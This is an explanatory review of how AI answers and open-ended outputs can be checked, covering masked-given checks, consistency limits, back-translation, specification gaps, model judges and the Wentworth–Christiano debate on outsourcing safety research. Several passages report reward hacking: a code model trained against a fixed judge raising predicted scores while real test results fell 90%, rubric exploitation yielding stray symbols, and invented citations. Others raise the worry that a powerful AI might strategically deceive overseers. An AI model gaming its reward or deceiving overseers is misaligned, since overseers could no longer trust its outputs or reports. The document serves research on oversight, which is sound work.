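A checker that reads the question correctly can recover only three of the four numbers from the correct answer, so it will reject $169 if it requires all four. Jiang and colleagues argue that irrelevant numbers do little harm when the check only ranks answers, because no candidate answer helps recover them. Here, $169 wins by three matches to none, provided the checker leaves Friday out. If the checker counts Friday, the wrong answer matches all four numbers.

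A checker may also be able to recover a number without using the answer. In an example from Deb and colleagues, a mother dresses three quarters of her octuplets in purple and a missing fraction in blue. The fraction is presumably one quarter, whatever the answer to the question. Of 50 questions on which their best method failed, ten had a blank of this kind. With such a blank, the recovered number tends to match the original for every candidate answer, which may be one reason the models tested by Jiang and colleagues recovered so many numbers from wrong answers.

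#### Shared misreadings

Suppose the shopping problem also states that the £46 includes £2 for delivery. The items then cost £44, so 36 + 2n = 44 and the answer is four notebooks. A solver who overlooks the delivery charge will answer five. A checker who also overlooks it will find that five notebooks and seven pens cost £46, and will accept the answer. The same checker would reject the correct answer, because four notebooks and eight pens cost £44.

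Hiding either price or the number of items doesn't reveal the error. Each recovery uses the same incomplete equation, so the recovered value matches the given one every time, even with the wrong answer of five notebooks.

Hiding the £2 delivery charge might expose the mistake. A program that picks out every number in the text will include the £2, even though the solver never used it, and the model then has to work out the charge. Five notebooks and seven pens already cost the full £46, which leaves £0 for delivery instead of £2.

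But if the checker treats delivery as an extra charge on top of the £46, it can't recover the £2, and the charge will look as irrelevant as Dana's Friday hours. A checker that ignores every number it can't recover will avoid some false rejections, but it will also miss the clue that the £2 provides.

### Conditions for independence

These failures, together with the experiments on hiding the first solution, suggest four conditions that make a checker less likely to repeat the solver's mistakes:

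- it uses a different operation from the solver, such as multiplying instead of solving an equation
- it reads the original problem again, not the solver's version of it
- it tests every given
- it doesn't see the solver's reasoning

The delivery example shows that even these conditions don't guarantee independence, because two readers can separately reread the same text and still misunderstand it in the same way. Recent checking methods each meet some of the conditions.

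#### Testing every condition

Zou and colleagues' method starts from the answer and checks it against all the problem's conditions, using algebra software for exact calculations. It then checks the solution step by step for faulty reasoning and missing cases. An answer must pass both checks, and so must any revised answer.

On 170 competition problems, the method's average accuracy was 13.5 points higher than that of the best published alternative tested. The tests covered seven model settings, including versions of GPT-5.4-Mini. Using both checks also worked better than using either alone, so working back from the answer still helps with 2026 models.

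However, the model that judges the conditions also sees the full solution. So does the backward checker in *AgentV-RL*, which lists the steps that must hold for the solution's conclusion to be true. Seeing the solution makes the check less independent, because a solver's reasoning can persuade a checker to accept a wrong answer, as Tu and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B.

#### Comparing with a summary

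*Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a language model has correctly turned a business problem into mathematics, such as the linear program for the bakery. One model summarises the problem's type and constraints. Another writes the mathematical version, using both the summary and the original description. A third translates the mathematics back into a summary without access to the original, and a fourth compares the two summaries.

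This check doesn't go back to the original text. If the first summary leaves out the bakery's sugar limit, the mathematical version may leave it out too, and the summaries will still match.

A separate check of the solution does use the original description. Without the sugar limit, the most profitable plan is four trays of cake. That plan needs 12 units of sugar and the bakery has six, so a model that rereads the description may detect the shortage.

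Both checks improved accuracy on IndustryOR, a set of industrial problems. Accuracy was 45% with both, 41% without the solution check, and 29% without the summary check. The larger drop without the summary check shows that comparing summaries can catch many mistakes, even though it misses those in the first summary.

The researchers also tested the checks on 30 correct mathematical versions and 270 they had deliberately damaged. When testing the summary check, they compared each version with a correct summary based on their own annotations, which removed the risk of a shared misreading. They report precision of 83% to 92% for this check, apparently meaning the share of rejected versions that were wrong. If so, the figures are unimpressive, because rejecting every version would have scored 90%.

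#### Reconstructing the question

*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) checks directly for misread questions. Its method gives a model only the solver's reasoning, has it reconstruct the question, and compares the result with the original. If the two differ too much, the solver probably answered a different question, and the method withholds the answer.

In the delivery example, a solver who overlooked the charge would write 5n + 3(12 − n) = 46. Someone who saw only this equation would reconstruct a question without a delivery charge, and comparing it with the original could reveal the omission. But this method would probably miss the slip that turns 46 − 36 into 12, because the right question can still be reconstructed from the reasoning. A masked-given check catches that slip but may miss the omitted charge, so the two methods complement each other.

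The method breaks the rule against seeing the solver's reasoning, but in a less risky way. The model that reads the reasoning doesn't have the original question, so the reasoning can't influence how it interprets that question.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested four models on nine sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. The method chose correctly whether to answer or hold back 73% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the best alternative. It compared the questions in three ways and decided whether they matched by a vote among the three results. On mathematics and general knowledge, one of the three, a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, scored 84% on its own, compared with 81% for the vote.

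That measure missed subtler changes. One question asked who "was not comfortable" using a phone, and the reconstruction asked who was "more likely" not to be comfortable using one. The measure might just as easily miss the loss of a few words about delivery.

*LEDOM* (2025) trains a language model on text in reverse order, then scores a solution by how probable the original question is, given that solution. Wrong solutions that left out a condition scored lower than correct ones. But a solution that repeats the whole question before making an arithmetic mistake might still score well.

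The table compares these methods with the original masked-given check.

| Method | Different operation | Original text | Givens tested | Solver's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | Depends on direction | Read again, with one number hidden | Each number in turn | Hidden |
| Zou and colleagues, backward check | Usually | Read again | All those the model lists | Visible |
| Liu and colleagues, summary check | Yes | Replaced by a summary | All those in the summary | Hidden |
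| Liu and colleagues, solution check | Yes | Read again | Left to the model | Hidden |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Yes | Used only for comparison | The whole question at once | Visible, without the question |

None of these methods requires the checker to be a different model from the solver. Zhao and colleagues looked at problems that models solved in their original form but failed in reverse, and found that models from the same family tended to fail on the same ones. Reversing a question therefore doesn't remove the similarities between related models.

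### Why consistency isn't enough

In *Relational Response Fields*, Song (2026) proves a general limit on checks that only compare a model's answers with one another. The theorem covers sets of answers linked by known rules. For instance, rewording a question shouldn't change its answer, and doubling every price should double the total.

Let z be the list of correct answers, and let Dz measure how far they depart from the rules. Suppose the model's answers are z + h, where the error h breaks none of the rules, so Dh = 0. Then D(z + h) = Dz. The wrong answers are as consistent as the correct ones, so no method that checks only consistency can tell them apart.

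Suppose a model answers three rewordings of the delivery problem, to which the correct answer is four. If it overlooks the charge every time, it answers five all three times, so its answers agree but are all wrong. If it overlooks the charge only once, it might answer four, four and five. Anyone who knows that at most one answer is wrong can tell that it is the five. If two could be wrong, they can't tell whether the correct answer is four or five.

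According to Song, if up to k answers may be wrong, one can always identify the errors if and only if every undetectable error affects more than 2k answers. With three rewordings, the only undetectable errors change all three answers by the same amount. Since 3 is more than 2 but less than 4, the condition holds for k = 1 and fails for k = 2.

More rewordings make more errors identifiable, but they don't help if the same misreading affects them all. Repeating an identical comparison adds nothing. It helps to have an *anchor*, which is evidence from outside the set of answers, such as the result of running a program.

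The £46 in a masked-given check comes from the problem, not from the model, but the checker still relies on its own calculation of the bill to connect it to the answer. If that calculation leaves out delivery, the wrong answer of five notebooks will match the £46. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the rules linking the answers are right.

Song therefore prefers constraints that people can inspect, such as an equation the answer must satisfy, to relations that another language model judges. For the delivery problem, someone would have to write 5n + 3(12 − n) + 2 = 46 and confirm that it matches the text. Substituting n = 5 then gives 48 instead of 46, so arithmetic is enough to reject the answer.

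## Whether open-ended tasks can be checked more easily than done

A task is open-ended when no written test settles whether an output is good. Examples are writing a persuasive essay, producing a promising research plan and making a comfortable chair. Nobody can write an equation for these tasks like 5n + 3(12 − n) + 2 = 46, which lets anyone check an answer to the delivery problem with arithmetic.

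### What an open-ended task lacks

Suppose a town council asks for an 800-word essay in favour of closing the high street to cars. A checker can count the words, but any 800 words will pass. In the shopping problem, a checker can detect any wrong number of notebooks because it gives a total other than £46. The council's request contains no similar value that a checker could recompute from the essay to test whether it is persuasive.

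Re-solving doesn't help much either. If two people get different numbers of notebooks, at least one is wrong, but two people who write the essay separately will produce different essays that may both be good.

The council has to accept or reject the essay long before it can see whether residents support the closure. Some consequences take much longer to appear. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* listed technologies such as zeppelins, supersonic transport and hydrogenated vegetable oil, whose problems emerged only after people had built and sold them, sometimes decades later. Another commenter thought few technical research tasks have such long delays, because running a program's tests or checking a proof gives quick feedback.

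Even a clear outcome may not show whose work was bad. A third comment gives the hypothetical example of a failed product that would have worked only if all 100 workers had done their parts correctly. The worker who built the backup yellow connector doesn't know whether it caused the failure, because finding the faulty part would be a large and expensive project.

### Translating a text back

Translation looks like an exception, because the checker has the original text and can try to recover it from the translation. The checker translates the translation back into the original language and compares the result with the original.

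Back-translation can catch mistakes such as the earlier translation of "Das Gift wirkt schnell" (the poison works quickly) as "The gift works quickly". Someone who translated that back into German would probably write "Das Geschenk wirkt schnell", using the word for a present, and the difference would expose the error. But a translator who thinks the German word "Gift" means "gift" would return the original sentence, and the error would go unnoticed.

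*ConsistencyChecker* (Hong, Yu and You, 2025) used round trips like this to score language models. Each model translated ten English paragraphs into other languages and back, up to three times in a row. The score measured how similar in meaning the final English version was to the original. For a group of models that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scores correlated above 0.7 with an automatic ranking from WMT 2024, an annual translation competition, although the scoring used none of the competition's reference translations.

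A high score doesn't mean that the translation reads well, though. Translating "It's raining cats and dogs" word for word gives "Il pleut des chats et des chiens", which sounds absurd in French but translates back to the exact original. A French speaker would say "Il pleut des cordes" (literally "it's raining ropes"), which might come back as "It's pouring" and score lower.

The comparison doesn't include the French, so a model that left the whole paragraph in English would get a perfect score. The scores probably tracked the competition ranking because all the models attempted ordinary translations, and the weaker ones lost more of the content. If developers rewarded a model for its round-trip scores, it could learn to translate word for word.

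Hong and colleagues applied the same idea to programs. For example, a model might rewrite a multiplication as repeated addition and then change it back. The researchers would then compare the outputs of the original and final programs on 20 inputs. This test doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so a program that was already wrong will pass if it stays wrong in the same way.

### The specification gap

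One could instead state formally what a good output must do and have a proof kernel confirm that the output does it. That leaves the *specification gap*, the difference between what the formal statement requires and what people wanted.

Suppose a hospital wants a program that writes nurses' rotas. Someone specifies that no nurse may work more than five shifts a week, and a proof checker confirms that the program always complies. But a program that always returns an empty rota also complies. Requiring at least three nurses on every shift rules out the empty rota but still allows three trainees to cover a night alone.

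The kernel always checks the formal statement correctly, but a person has to notice what the statement leaves out. A proof can't replace that check, because proving that the specification matches what the hospital wants would first require a formal statement of what the hospital wants.

Testing a specification on outputs that people know are bad can reveal missing conditions. For example, a specification for a rota needs another condition if it accepts an empty one. These tests catch only failures that somebody has thought of.

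The gap is small for a famous conjecture, whose statement is short and familiar to many mathematicians, and fairly small for a property such as "this program never crashes with a memory error". A whole app is much harder to specify. The comment about the yellow connector also gives the example of hiring a contractor to write part of an app, and estimates that expressing what one wants in a formal language is "as-much-or-more-work as writing the code would be". In that case, the human's share of the check can take longer than the task.

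The same comment describes a hypothetical AI system that supplies a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is best by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer could confirm every step and still not know whether the proof's assumptions described those values correctly.

Even an output that meets a perfect specification may not be what someone needs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) compared language models' correct solutions to 382 competition problems. To measure wordiness, they had another model shorten each solution as much as possible without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. Most quality measures were only weakly related to how often a model was correct.

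Petrov and colleagues don't treat shorter proofs as better, because an expert may prefer a compressed argument while a student needs the steps it leaves out. They think only one of their five measures, the ability to use a method on request, has a direction that is better for everyone. Checking the quality of a correct proof therefore requires knowing who will read it.

### The dispute over outsourced work

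People regularly pay for work they couldn't do themselves. If they can judge it well, they may also be able to judge work by AI systems. Wentworth doubts they can, and he considers this his main disagreement with Christiano.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth considers things he has bought, such as his keyboard, water bottle and refrigerator. He expects that close research into any one of them would usually reveal flaws that are "either nonobvious or nonsalient to me" but would have been worth the cost of fixing. He misses these flaws because, he writes, "I don't know what to pay attention to". They don't affect what he buys, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

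In his example, people automatically bend their necks to look at a badly placed screen, and their necks become sore much later. By then, connecting the pain with the desk takes some investigation.

Wentworth expects outsourced research on AI safety to go wrong in the same way, with results that look fine but have serious flaws nobody knew to look for. He says Christiano thinks such flaws are the exception. Christiano did not reply to the post, but one commenter who defended his position denied that he thinks checking is generally easy. As an example, the commenter said Christiano recognises that it is hard to tell, when hiring, whether someone is good at their job.

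The same commenter argued that the most important property of a chair is that one can sit on it, and that checking this is much easier than making a chair. Similarly, anyone can tell whether a water bottle leaks. Wentworth agreed that some properties are easy to check, but replied that these "do not typically include all the properties which are important to us".

Another commenter who shares Christiano's view objected that Wentworth had changed the claim from "checking is easier than doing" to "checking is easy". A fridge with hidden flaws is a counterexample to the first claim only if building a better fridge from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaws.

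Checking an open-ended task can be far easier than doing it and still miss flaws. Suppose 20 properties of a desk will matter to its buyer, who knows to check only 15 of them. Checking those 15 takes ten minutes, while building a desk would take days. But if each of the other five properties has an independent 30% chance of being bad, there is an 83% chance that the buyer will miss at least one flaw.

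Whether that matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. A flaw in a desk might cause a sore neck. Wentworth argues that with a powerful AI system, a single hard-to-check property could be enough to block outsourcing if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceiving people and whether it builds another AI system. The commenter who had brought up chairs replied that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect. Finding the simpler forms would be evidence that the training method produces deceptive systems, and developers could then stop and investigate.

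#### Judging one part of a plan

A programmer in the discussion found that the difficulty of checking work depends on how much of it one looks at. If a colleague takes over and writes the next step of the programmer's code, the result is confusing, and it would have been better to write it oneself. Reviewing a whole change that the colleague has finished is much faster than writing it. But the review may not show whether the product needed that feature, which can take months of use to find out, and it is even harder to tell whether the company is developing the right product.

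A commenter who said they agreed "far more with Paul Christiano than with John Wentworth" thought this case was unusual and that people can more often "locally verify something without having to execute the global plan". Neither of them had counts of how often this is possible. The programmer's example suggests that the answer depends on the question even within one project, since reviewing the code is a local check but deciding whether to build the feature is not.

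Help from someone else can also narrow what a person has to check. Leike points out that people miss many bugs in large programs, but that once a language model flags a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it. Similarly, a buyer who hears that screen height matters can measure it. This addresses Wentworth's complaint about not knowing where to look, but it doesn't catch flaws that the helper also misses.

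#### The air conditioner test

Wentworth tested one product that he and Christiano had argued about, a portable air conditioner with a single hose. The unit removes heat by blowing indoor air outside, so warm air leaks into the room to replace it. A second hose reduces this problem by supplying outdoor air to carry the heat away. In *Preregistration*, Wentworth wrote that he didn't think buyers would choose a single-hose unit if they recognised the problem, given how little a second hose costs.

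In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth reports that, by the measure he had chosen in advance, the second hose helped much less than either man had predicted. He also concluded that this measure mostly failed to capture what he wanted to know, so even a physical test of a single household product had a specification gap. He then estimated the unit's performance in other ways, but warned readers to be suspicious of that analysis because he hadn't planned it beforehand.

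### Rubrics, model judges and selection

AI developers can't wait for an essay's consequences every time they score one, so they use rubrics and model judges instead. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, such as whether the essay answers the strongest objection. A *model judge* is a language model that scores an output, often with a rubric, or picks the better of two outputs.

Suppose a language model writes N drafts and a judge keeps the one with the highest score. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose scores are unrelated to quality. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves that, in a simple mathematical model, the expected improvement over an average draft is ρ times what a perfect judge would achieve.

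Let G be a draft's true quality and P its score, each measured in standard deviations from its average. If they follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) · Z

where Z is the part of quality that the score misses. The choice of draft depends only on the scores, and Z is independent of them, so Z averages zero for the chosen draft. The chosen draft's expected quality is therefore ρ times the expected highest score. A perfect judge has ρ = 1 and gets the full amount.

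With 100 drafts, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation ρ between score and quality is 0.5, the chosen draft's quality is on average about 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, roughly what a perfect judge would get from six drafts. The score also overstates the chosen draft's quality by about 1.25 standard deviations, even though scores are right on average across all the drafts.

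This result assumes that the drafts are independent and come from a single source that doesn't change in response to the judge. It also assumes that score and quality have the same straight-line relationship among exceptional drafts as among ordinary ones.

Real judges can deviate far from the formula. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a simple learned judge on computer-generated programs, where running each program gave its true quality. The judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with true quality, but when it picked from 4,096 programs, its choices were on average only 32% as good as the best ones. Language models that judged Python code without running it had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet their choices from 32 programs were 74% as good as the best. Both percentages include the quality that a randomly chosen program would have had, so the judges achieved a smaller share of the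 possible improvement, and the comparison with ρ is rough.

One reason for the difference is that ordinary correlation reflects all the drafts, while selection depends on how well the judge ranks the top ones. Reddy M and Karmakar predicted the language models' results with a median error of about 4% by using a correlation between rankings and the actual distribution of quality.

Selecting programs by a judge's scores also exposes the judge's mistakes, even when no one is trying to fool it. For 13% of the problems whose solutions varied in quality, an ordinary sample of 32 programs included at least one that the weaker judge scored 0.8 or higher but whose true score was 0.2 or lower. A stronger language model was a more reliable judge overall, and its performance didn't fall significantly as the number of programs grew from 2 to 32.

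#### Why training against a judge can do worse

In the normal model, extra drafts always help if ρ is above zero, even if they help slowly. Training can still make the outputs worse, because it changes the source of the drafts. In student essays, the number of citations may correlate with quality, since careful writers tend to cite more. But a model rewarded for citations can learn to invent them, and then the correlation measured on student essays no longer applies.

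Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A comment in a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which concerns using AI systems to do AI safety research, applies the law to human reviewers. It argues that selecting research that looks promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer, and concludes that "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem".

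Reddy M and Karmakar observed the effect when they trained a model to write code. Its reward came from a second model that was trained to predict test results and then kept fixed. The predicted scores kept rising while the first model's real test results fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the second model with a 10% stream of real results, the final test results were six times as good as with the fixed version.

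That remedy depends on having true results to train on. Tests can supply these for a program, but for an essay or a research plan, developers would need either more human judgements, which can have the same blind spots as the judge, or outcomes that may take years to arrive.

### The case that creative work is easier to check

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, accept that fixed rubrics fail under training but argue that judging is still easier than writing, and that the gap is larger in creative work. A good story has to be both well written and different from existing stories. The need for novelty makes the writer's search harder, while a reader still only has to compare the results. This part of their argument is informal, and they didn't measure whether the gap is larger in fiction than in mathematics or programming.

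One experiment tested whether models can pick out their own better stories. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each wrote several stories for a prompt and compared them in pairs to choose a favourite. GPT-5.2, whose judgments served as a proxy for true quality, judged the favourite better than a single unselected story more than half the time. This rate rose with the number of stories the model chose from and was higher for the larger model.

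This is a fairly weak test of whether judging is easier than writing. Motwani and colleagues count any improvement from selection as a gap between the two, and a judge only slightly better than chance will produce some improvement if the stories vary in quality. The test also doesn't compare the effort of judging with the effort of writing, even though choosing among eight stories this way takes 28 comparisons.

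The stronger evidence comes from training. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes eight stories for a prompt.
2. A fixed copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
3. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a new criterion, up to 13. The newest one counts for half of the reward and the earlier ones share the other half.

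The changing target is meant to keep the model from exploiting any one criterion for long. In a separate test, Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

They compared their method with training on a fixed rubric that gives each output a single score. The first row of the table shows how often GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories over the original Qwen3-4B's. The other rows show the improvement on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and on a subset of it that uses only criteria validated by several medical professionals.

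| | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Stories preferred to the original model's | 57.5% | 73.9% |
| HealthBench, all criteria | +8.3% | +14.6% |
| HealthBench, validated criteria | +7.5% | +25.4% |

With the fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum while the stories showed no consistent improvement, and some contained strings of stray symbols. With the changing rubric, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps. People as well as other language models found an improvement. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time.

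A model can therefore learn from its own judgement on a task with no exact test. But Qwen3-4B started from a low level, and even after training it won only 27.9% of comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same family.

The kind of judgement mattered too. When Motwani and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparisons with separate scores for each story, the preference rate fell from 73.9% to 55.7%. On HealthBench, the same change only reduced the improvement from 14.6% to 13.4%. They suggest the drop was smaller there because health criteria are more concrete, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. Scoring a story's plot consistently is harder than saying which of two plots is better.

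Fiction may also be unusually easy to check because readers' enjoyment is a large part of what makes a story good, so asking readers comes close to measuring quality directly. The quality of health advice depends on whether patients get better, which HealthBench doesn't measure. A research plan is similar, since reviewers can like a plan that later fails.

### Judging research

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that research is easier to evaluate when experiments or formal methods can test it, and harder when it is mainly conceptual. Experimental results can still be hard to judge.

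Before repeating their judge experiments with more complicated programs, Reddy M and Karmakar wrote down ten predictions and how they would test each one. Three failed. One was that the simple judge's choices would eventually get worse as it picked from more programs, as they had in a smaller experiment. Instead, they stopped improving but didn't clearly get worse. Anyone who had relied on the smaller experiment alone would have been too confident that the choices would decline.

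The test of another prediction was faulty because it compared a stronger judge's final result with the best of 13 noisy measurements. That comparison would tend to show a decline even if the judge was steadily improving. A better test showed no decline. Writing down a criterion in advance stops researchers from choosing a convenient one later, but someone still has to check that it measures the right thing.

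Some mistakes in a write-up are much easier to catch than others. Reddy M and Karmakar write that six of the ten predictions passed, but their list of verdicts contains five passes and one partial pass. A reader can find this discrepancy by counting the verdicts, without rerunning any experiments or following the theory.

Conceptual research offers fewer checks like these and depends more on expert judgement. Suppose human researchers have answered a question but not yet published their answer, and they judge an AI system's work on the same question. Like a teacher with an answer key, they can compare the work with an answer they already have. Their rejection would be good evidence that the work is unsatisfactory, but weaker evidence that a reviewer new to the question would have spotted the problems. They may also favour their own approach.

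The number of papers can also be a problem if AI makes them much quicker to write. If a conference receives 1,600 papers and each paper gets three reviewers who spend ten hours each on it, reviewing takes 48,000 hours, however quickly the papers were written. Checking a proof may take far less work than people once needed to find it, but it may still take more human time than producing the proof with AI.

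Language models can take over some of the reviewing. Petrov and colleagues had one compare each solution's final answer with the known answer and then look for gaps in the argument. This check gave the right verdict on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions, according to GPT-5.4's judgements and a manual review of the cases where GPT-5.4 and the check disagreed. But new research has no known answer to compare against.

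Reviewers may also want to know whether the authors understand a proof that AI helped to write, and a proof kernel can't test that. A conference could ask for a video of an author explaining the work, but this would be an imperfect test, since an author could rehearse an explanation without being able to answer questions about it.

Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports that a group of theory faculty has proposed a more direct test for hiring. Committees would consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026 and at most three from then on, and would test how well the candidate understands them.
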